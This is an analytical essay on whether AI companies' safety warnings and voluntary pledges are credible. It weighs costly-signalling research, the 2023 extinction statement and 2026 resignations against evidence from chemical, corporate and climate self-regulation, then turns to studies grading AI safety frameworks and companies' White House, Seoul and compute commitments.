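Anyone can say they care about AI safety, so saying it is a weak marker of group membership. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) why some religious groups demand odd clothing, strict diets and other sacrifices. These demands keep out people who would enjoy the benefits of membership without contributing.

*Cooperation through unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) describes a laboratory test in which subjects divided money between themselves and a group, and the experimenters multiplied whatever went to the group. Subjects could choose which kind of group to enter. In the strictest kind, they received only 55 cents for each dollar they kept. Someone with $10 who kept $1 would lose 45 cents by joining, while someone who kept $9 would lose $4.05. This again meets Spence's condition, because the sacrifice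 costs more for people who lack the quality it signals.

More than half of the cooperative subjects chose to make the sacrifice, and most of the uncooperative ones refused. Members of the strictest groups gave about 85% of their money, compared with 35% in moderately strict groups and 15% in the least strict. Part of that difference arose because the rule itself made keeping money less attractive in strict groups.

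A sacrifice of this kind is evidence of commitment, but not that the group is right. Jehovah's Witnesses and ultra-Orthodox Jews, two examples from Aimone and colleagues, both make large sacrifices for their beliefs, which cannot all be true because some contradict each other.

Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit, and Amodei's "race to the top" depends on that. But the reputation screens recruits only if they have to give something up to join. If Anthropic pays as well as its rivals, a researcher who is indifferent to safety can take the job and learn to talk like their colleagues.

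### Four levels of meaning

Some writers on AI use the term "simulacra levels" for the different things a speaker can be doing with one sentence, for example if an executive says, "AI could wipe out humanity." Benjamin Hoffman and Jessica Taylor adapted the idea from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, and Mowshowitz's *Simulacra Levels Summary* gives a short version.

| Level | What the executive means |
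|---|---|
| 1 | AI could wipe out humanity. |
| 2 | I want you to act as if it could, for example by passing the law I support. |
| 3 | I'm with the people who take this danger seriously. |
| 4 | This feels like the thing for someone in my position to say. |

Mowshowitz points out that speakers at level 2 mostly say true things, because the truth often persuades best, but they would say something else if it worked better. Statements that mark group membership belong to level 3. He thinks speakers at level 4 are occasionally strategic but mostly follow their instincts about what sounds right. A commenter on Hoffman's *Simulacra and Subjectivity* (2020) distinguished levels 3 and 4 differently, saying that people at level 3 want their own side to win, while people at level 4 want to be on whichever side wins.

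Hoffman's own third level covers more than signals of group membership. In his example, someone says there is food over there, and the listeners hear a proposal to go that way. That is closer to a coordination signal than to a signal of membership, so the term "level 3" can blur the difference between them.

The levels are more useful as a list of questions than as a theory. Mowshowitz says every statement has some effect on all four levels at once, so no single observation could prove that a speaker was at level 3. One reviewer of Hoffman's post complained that these labels had rarely, if ever, helped predict what a speaker or an institution would do.

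### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers. Dario Amodei also signed. A forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, says that executives from Microsoft and Google signed, "but notably not Meta".

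The sentence called for no specific action, so signers had nothing to break, and it was nearly useless as a coordination signal. Its organisers were fairly open about wanting a marker of group membership. AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes their preamble, which said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the worst risks and that the organisers wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule could now point to Hinton and Bengio.

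If the organisers were right about that difficulty, the early signers took a small risk with their reputations. Each respected person who signed made it safer for others to sign. That let more people say what they believed, but it also made each new warning weaker evidence of the speaker's conviction.

### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

A "doomer" expects AI to end in catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" wants AI to develop faster. Some accelerationists call themselves that, while "doomer" is more often an insult. David Sacks blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

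These labels combine several separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, whether slowing down would help, whether governments should regulate AI, and which companies deserve trust. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fits neither label. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI might kill everyone by 2030, but he also objected to what he called lies about the career of a researcher who had warned of it.

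### The resignations of 2026

The researcher Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than on safety. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that some safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February. Coxon's departure on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had spent about three years at the two companies and wrote on X that neither was acting responsibly. He added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

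Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). He still had equity in OpenAI, and his post made him famous. But he said he was leaving the industry, so he probably gave up a lot of money.

He also departed from the critics' case, telling Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he said he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later, and he thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

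Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was making a sincere effort, but admitted that it had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent AI aligned (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). A high estimate might win him respect among people who worry about AI. His admission about the plan is more informative, because it embarrassed the company and he was staying there.

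Marcus notes that Coxon was in a position to know what people at these companies think, but that some of his claims about the future were speculative or outside his expertise. His resignation is good evidence that some insiders sincerely fear extinction, but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

### The claim that warnings are marketing

Many critics think these warnings sell the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour makes the case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who say their products could end humanity are saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", the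 use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote technology. He criticizes journalists for repeating Coxon's and Hubinger's claims without asking for evidence.

The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares in September. According to ABC News, they used Coxon's post to highlight their own safety efforts. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training.

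However, people gave these warnings before the companies existed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to sell at the time. Many who signed the one-sentence 2023 statement were academics who had no AI product either.

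The warnings also put the companies' business at risk. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, noting that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger (Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). A company that only wanted to look powerful could warn of a danger less likely to get its product banned. A cynic can answer that the companies expect such bills to fail and hope for milder rules that suit them.

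Hubinger's statement is also harder to explain as marketing than an announcement of impressive hacking skills, because few customers want a product its makers might not be able to control.

A company's sincere beliefs can still be commercially useful, and it can choose which of them to publicise. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI. Her objection applies even if the executives are sincere.

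### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the sentence Amodei signed in 2023, joined a campaign against his company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also says that the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) makes clear that the campaign was timed to Anthropic's share offering.

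The signers come from different camps. They include Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist who posts as "Beff Jezos" and whom Constantin (2026) singled out in *'Not a safe AI company'*, as well as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Gary Marcus. They can oppose Anthropic for incompatible reasons, since someone who wants a pause can sign because of the racing and an accelerationist because of the lobbying. Readers can therefore infer from a signature that the signer opposes Anthropic, but very little about whether the signer fears extinction.

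Agreement between opponents is usually good evidence, because they are unlikely to share a bias. The evidence is weaker here because each camp may have been persuaded by a different part of the text. Some signers also have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

Readers can check some of the signers' charges. Anthropic did weaken its pledges when it dropped the promise to pause. "Quietly" fits the footnote of October 2024 better than the rewrite of February 2026, which the company announced and Karnofsky defended at length. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises, so the charge applies to them too. The signers answer that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a fair reason to accuse it of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The signers also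 don't say what standard a safe AI company would meet.

### How the idea can mislead

Readers who have called a statement tribal may be tempted not to check whether it is true. An admirer of Anthropic can dismiss the November statement as the work of doomers and accelerationists without asking whether the pledges changed, and a critic can dismiss Hubinger's estimate as the sort of thing people at Anthropic say. In a comment that Hoffman quotes, Zack Davis describes listeners who hear "God doesn't exist" only as an attempt to weaken the religious side, and can no longer hear it as a claim that might be correct.

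If members of a group are equally likely to say X whether or not it is true, their saying it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for or against X. A reader who thought X was 30% likely before hearing them should still think so, rather than lowering the estimate to 5%. The statement also doesn't weaken other evidence for X.

### Signs that a statement is only a marker

An outsider can compare what a speaker tells different audiences in the same month. The speaker can reasonably emphasise jobs to a union and hacking to a bank, but their estimate of the danger should not change. If an executive tells safety researchers that catastrophe is likely and tells customers that it is unlikely, the executive is probably telling at least one group what it wants to hear. Consistent wording is weaker evidence, since people also repeat slogans word for word.

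Readers can also check whether speakers ever contradict their own side. Coxon did when he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, Hubinger did when he said Anthropic had no plan, and Marcus did when he defended a man whose prediction he rejected. Some people build their careers on being independent, so a specific admission that helps an opponent is better evidence than a general reputation for speaking freely.

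Speakers who care about the facts should apply the same standard to friends and rivals. Someone who condemns Anthropic's escape clause should also object to OpenAI's, or explain why the two differ. Their estimates of risk should also be able to fall as well as rise. If a speaker becomes more worried after every bad incident and never less worried after a good test result, the estimate probably depends on something besides the evidence.

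## How voluntary pledges have worked in other industries

Most AI companies' pledges are too recent to compare with a long record of conduct. Chemical makers, large American employers and companies with climate targets have made similar pledges for longer, and researchers have checked many of those pledges against data on pollution, accidents and legal violations.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt policies because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. If a policy would interfere with daily work, people keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A hospital, for example, can count the patients it treats and avoid counting those it cures. Nobody has to lie, because the policy exists, staff fill in its forms, and everyone assumes in good faith that it works. An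 AI company could likewise complete every test in its safety framework and still release the same models on the same dates as it would have without the framework.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. King and Lenox describe the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their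 own progress every year, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, 130 to 160 of which were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

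Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This doesn't prove that the programme slowed their improvement, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. However, that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. None of their tests showed members improving faster than non-members.

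The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so the association could truthfully claim great progress. But after 1990, companies outside the association improved faster than they had before, while members did not. Detecting this difference required the non-members' figures.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because dirtier companies may be keener to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, they looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join without affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow readier to join, but it should not change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted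 pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

The exact figure deserves some caution, because the method fails if a company uses what it learned in Louisiana to clean up in New Jersey, and because the results depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger with fewer plants, reported that members' air pollution, relative to their size, had fallen faster than other companies', by 11.8% a year against 2.6%. After adjustment, that version found no average benefit from membership, and in some tests a harm of 7–9%. The two versions differ on the harm, but neither found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

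The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, still a useful improvement.

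One plausible explanation is that members had a selfish reason to adopt the programme's advice on accidents, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep promises to protect their models from theft more reliably than promises that mainly protect strangers. The accident result also suggests that a company can take one part of a pledge seriously and adopt another only on paper, so a reader shouldn't judge a whole safety framework by the section the company follows best.

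### When outsiders began to check

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the chemical industry responded to the early findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the industry also required every member to be certified by an independent auditor.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference in two studies of voluntary programs. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could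 have missed a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare.

The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its risks, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing modest goals. This can't be the whole explanation, because ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, also certifies management systems, and studies by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) and by Michael Toffel (2006) found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than others. Companies chose whether to seek ISO certification, whereas every member of the chemical association had to be certified. The ISO results may therefore partly reflect which companies volunteered, although both studies tried to allow for this.

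The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them.

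This evidence is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care because almost every nuclear company joined at once. Researchers had no group of non-members to compare them with, and regulation might have made the plants safer anyway.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a Business Roundtable statement promising to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had held since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. Newspapers called the new statement a turning point.

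For *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?* (2020), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked 173 of the companies that signed the statement who had approved the decision. A company's board normally votes on a major change of direction. In 47 of the 48 companies that gave a clear answer, however, the chief executive had approved the decision without the board. Most companies did not reply, but this is probably not a serious weakness, because a company whose board had voted for the statement would have had every reason to say so.

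Two of the companies said they had signed because they already treated these groups well. On that reading, the statement described their existing conduct and required no change, so it would be a poor promise but could still be true.

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined the documents of 128 public companies that had signed the statement. Within two years, 105 had updated their governance guidelines, the official rules that direct their boards. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests that didn't mention anyone else's.

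Shareholders of 26 of the companies proposed measures to put the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said explicitly that signing the statement had not required them to change anything. This is unusually good evidence because the companies were explaining to regulators and investors what their own promise meant.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared the conduct of 141 companies that signed a voluntary pledge with that of 3,961 other companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signers in size, growth, profits and other respects. Signers were 21 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. Signers did not close the overall gap after signing, or even narrow it, and their carbon emissions were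 no better than their peers'. The period studied after signing was short and included the start of the pandemic, so signers could have improved later.

Dammann and Lawrence disagree. In *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (2024), they argue that the statement was a costly signal, because insincere signers run a greater risk of public shaming later. They found that signers had higher ratings for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment. The ratings for employees and communities also improved in later years. Signers were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

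Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored signers above their peers. They argue that these ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses and are unrelated to its record of violations or emissions. If so, signers score higher mostly because they disclose more. Violation records are also imperfect, since they include only what inspectors find.

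Leaving Russia is better evidence than a rating because it was an action, often an expensive one. But the difference was small, and companies were under intense public pressure to leave. The two sets of results would both make sense if the companies that sign are the ones that care about their public image. Such companies might respond quickly to a heavily publicized crisis but still neglect safety violations that bring a fine of a few thousand dollars and no publicity.

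### Climate disclosures and expired targets

Climate reports allow a more direct test of vague language. Julia Bingler and colleagues, in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (2024), trained a language model to find climate commitments in the annual reports of large companies around the world and to judge whether each was specific. "We are working to shrink our footprint" would count as vague, and "we will cut our trucks' emissions by 20% by 2030" as specific. Their measure of cheap talk is the vague share of all such passages:

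cheap talk index = vague commitments ÷ all commitments

Cheap talk in the economists' sense can also be precise, so the index measures something narrower. Still, companies with more vague commitments tended to have faster-growing emissions and more bad press. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure scheme were vaguer than others, while those targeted by a coalition of investors were more specific. These are correlations, and the investors may have chosen companies that were already more specific.

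A specific target is useful only if somebody checks whether it was met. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu checked 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets and another 320 had stopped mentioning theirs. By the unravelling argument, readers should have treated that silence as failure, which would bring the share of missed targets to 39%.

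The press reported on only three of the 88 failures, and the companies' share prices and environmental ratings did not measurably suffer. Yet when companies first announced these targets, their ratings and press coverage had improved.

If the press reports 3 of every 88 missed targets, a company that is certain to miss its target still gains by announcing it, unless exposure would hurt the company at least 29 times as much as the announcement helps. About three in five of the companies still met their targets, which suggests that pledges can be meaningful even when the penalty for breaking them is weak, though some targets may have been easy and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

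Voluntary disclosure sometimes reflects good performance. In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2008), Peter Clarkson and colleagues studied 191 American companies in five heavily polluting industries, including chemicals, mining and oil, and found that the cleaner companies disclosed more. Their scoring system favoured "hard" information, such as measured emissions, which a dirty company cannot easily imitate, whereas Bingler's team counted vague commitments, which any company can write. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a reader should give little weight to a report's length and more to how many of its figures a worse company could not have published.

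### Which features mattered, and whether they would work for AI

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have clear and impartial checks, and give members a forum for revising the rules. The studies above broadly support the first two points. Because AI companies differ from chemical makers, some of these features are easier for them to copy and others much harder.

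Specific targets are hard to write for AI because the risks are hard to measure. There is no agreed unit, for example, for how close a model is to escaping human control. Chemical plants emit known substances that can be measured in pounds, and the law made them report the amounts. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is now one of them. AI companies can more easily promise procedures, such as running a test every six months or publishing a report every quarter. Outsiders can check these promises, which makes them better than vague aims, but a company can keep them without achieving a specific result. Responsible Care was also a list of procedures, and its members could follow them without polluting less.

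Outside audits have the same difficulty. An auditor who confirms that an AI company has a risk committee and a written process is doing roughly what the chemical industry's auditors did from 2005, which had no measurable benefit. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more demanding, because the reviewers judge whether the company's conclusion about risk is justified. The White House accord doesn't specify which kind of audit the companies must buy.

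Expulsion is a weak threat in most industries. Members expelled from the chemical association would at least have lost the benefit of its lobbying and contacts, whereas a company that left the Seoul pledge would lose only its place on a list. King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often limits how far rivals can punish one another. AI companies face the same difficulty with any agreement to slow down. Penalties are more practical if they come from outside the industry, as they did for nuclear power.

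Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, and each could suffer for another's accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why shared reputation is not enough. When one company fails, much of the harm falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Companies that do this are easier to spot in a small group. But nuclear companies faced limited competition and could share safety lessons without losing customers, while AI companies are racing each other.

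Whether the board approved a pledge is a useful test for AI companies too, since it is easy to ask about and hard to fake. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its safety framework, so the framework passes this test, which nearly all the Roundtable companies in the survey failed. Within hours, Altman endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, so OpenAI's board is unlikely to have voted on his wording. Board approval is evidence that a company took a promise seriously at the time, but the same board can withdraw the promise later, as Anthropic's did with the pledge to pause.

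Public ratings might also help. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley studied thousands of public companies and found that those with more competitors that had been rated were more likely to cut their toxic emissions, according to The Society Pages. The effect depended on how competitive and closely regulated the industry was. AI companies already receive grades from groups such as the Future of Life Institute. But those grades are based largely on what companies publish, so they could reward disclosure over conduct, as corporate responsibility ratings seem to have done.

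Even if a feature such as audits works for AI companies, outsiders may struggle to prove it. Researchers needed a decade of data from thousands of plants to judge Responsible Care, and only about a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks. Suppose that audits halved a company's yearly chance of a serious incident, from 50% to 25%. With six audited companies and six others, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that the audited group had at least as many serious incidents as the other group in a given year. More years of data would help less than they did with chemicals, because AI companies keep changing their models and their rules. Anthropic has revised its policy so often that a study of any one version would usually have only a few months of conduct to examine.

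## How far AI companies have kept their commitments

There are too few AI companies, and their records are too short, for a study like those of Responsible Care. Researchers have instead graded the companies' promises and looked for signs that the companies kept them. These are separate measurements, because a company can keep all its promises by promising very little. The leading companies do badly on the first, where the best safety framework scored 34% in one study, and fairly well on the second, where the best record scored 83% in another.

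### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on any criterion it did not mention, and firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

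The totals are low partly because they measure AI companies against the nuclear and aviation industries, which have had decades to develop their practices. Comparing AI companies with one another is fairer. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. It would combine G42's yearly outside audits, Amazon's detailed account of its security, Anthropic's timetable for testing, and OpenAI's board committee with the power to reverse decisions. However, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies other than the five leading developers. Those companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

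Many of the promises leave the decision to the company. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". Google DeepMind offers "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its Critical level, but its leaders are "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all received 50%, the highest mark given, on the criterion for halting development, even though OpenAI promises to halt and xAI says only that it may shut a system down.

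A precise promise is easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate", which sets no deadline to miss. Anthropic was the only company to receive full marks for saying how often it would test its models, and it had to admit finishing three days late under an earlier version of that timetable.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. Some of the new wording was weaker.

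| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is research speeding up substantially from "historical rates" |
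| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or wants more freedom. There may still have been good reasons for them. Google DeepMind might have concluded that doubling was the wrong threshold, and its framework was still the only one to cover all four kinds of risk on the researchers' list. Anthropic did explain its decision at length when it dropped its promise to pause.

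That promise still counted towards Anthropic's 34%, because the grades cover version 2.2 of its policy, not the February 2026 rewrite. A new grading could also raise some scores. All twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and Anthropic has since said that its embedded evaluators can publish without its editorial control. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent, but it covers much more than companies' frameworks.

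### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies did rather than how they worded their statements. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the action in question. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, then settled the rest with their colleagues.

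The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest and Apple lowest, at 13%. The eight companies that appear in both studies rank in nearly the same order in each.

| Company | Strength of its safety framework | White House commitments it could show it had kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
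| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that companies with stronger policies also do more. But both studies relied on what companies publish, so a company with many staff writing about safety would do well in both.

The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The gap seems to be between the big developers and everyone else, so it doesn't show that early signers are more sincere. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices, and these six had the highest scores of all. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as several of the later signers.

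Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Their average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated because companies that make neither images nor audio received the points automatically. Apple makes both and received none of the four points available. Its overall score was four points, so it would have scored eight if it didn't make such models. Among the eight companies that make them, the average was 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

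Companies could also earn some points by doing very little. All sixteen got one for joining a forum to share information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All sixteen also published what their models can do, which companies would do anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report what they did about each commitment within six months, partly to show whether they changed anything because of it.

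### The Seoul pledge

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed have published one. The other eight are IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR does not count, and six that Stelling and colleagues name as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Mistral and Zhipu still had no full framework 17 months after the deadline.

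xAI met the deadline with a draft and published the final version in August, six months late. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so they had kept this part of the promise before they made it. The pledge can therefore take credit for at most nine of the twelve frameworks.

A reader in 2024 would still have been right to expect signers to be more likely than other companies to publish frameworks. All twelve companies with frameworks had signed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did neither. However, companies that already planned to publish had the least reason not to sign.

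Publishing was also the easiest part of the commitments. In the SaferAI study, every company scored below 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". AI researchers need this computing power for their experiments, and other teams could have used it to build products, so this looked like an expensive promise with a number that people could check.

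OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, days after both its leaders left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Five of them said the problem grew worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

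OpenAI promised a share of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and it had four years to provide that share. If it had 100 units then and has 1,000 by 2027, it would owe 20 units, or 2% of the later total. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect equal amounts each year or almost everything in the final year.

It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. "This effort" seems to mean the new team, but the announcement later gives the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says that many teams would contribute.

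In the summer of 2024 five senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, they asked how the company would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". This differed from the original promise because it covered all safety research and left out the limit to computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise, NDTV reported. OpenAI also said that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team.

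In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected other teams to contribute, which partly supports this answer. But the announcement does not support counting all safety work. OpenAI described the team's research as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so a reader would not have expected that work to use up the 20%.

This difference in wording could determine whether OpenAI keeps its promise. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety in August 2026. If any safety work counts, and OpenAI has grown enough since 2023, the computing power for its new monitoring might be enough to fulfil the promise. Under the original wording, that computing power would hardly count, because monitoring current models is not research on controlling superintelligence.

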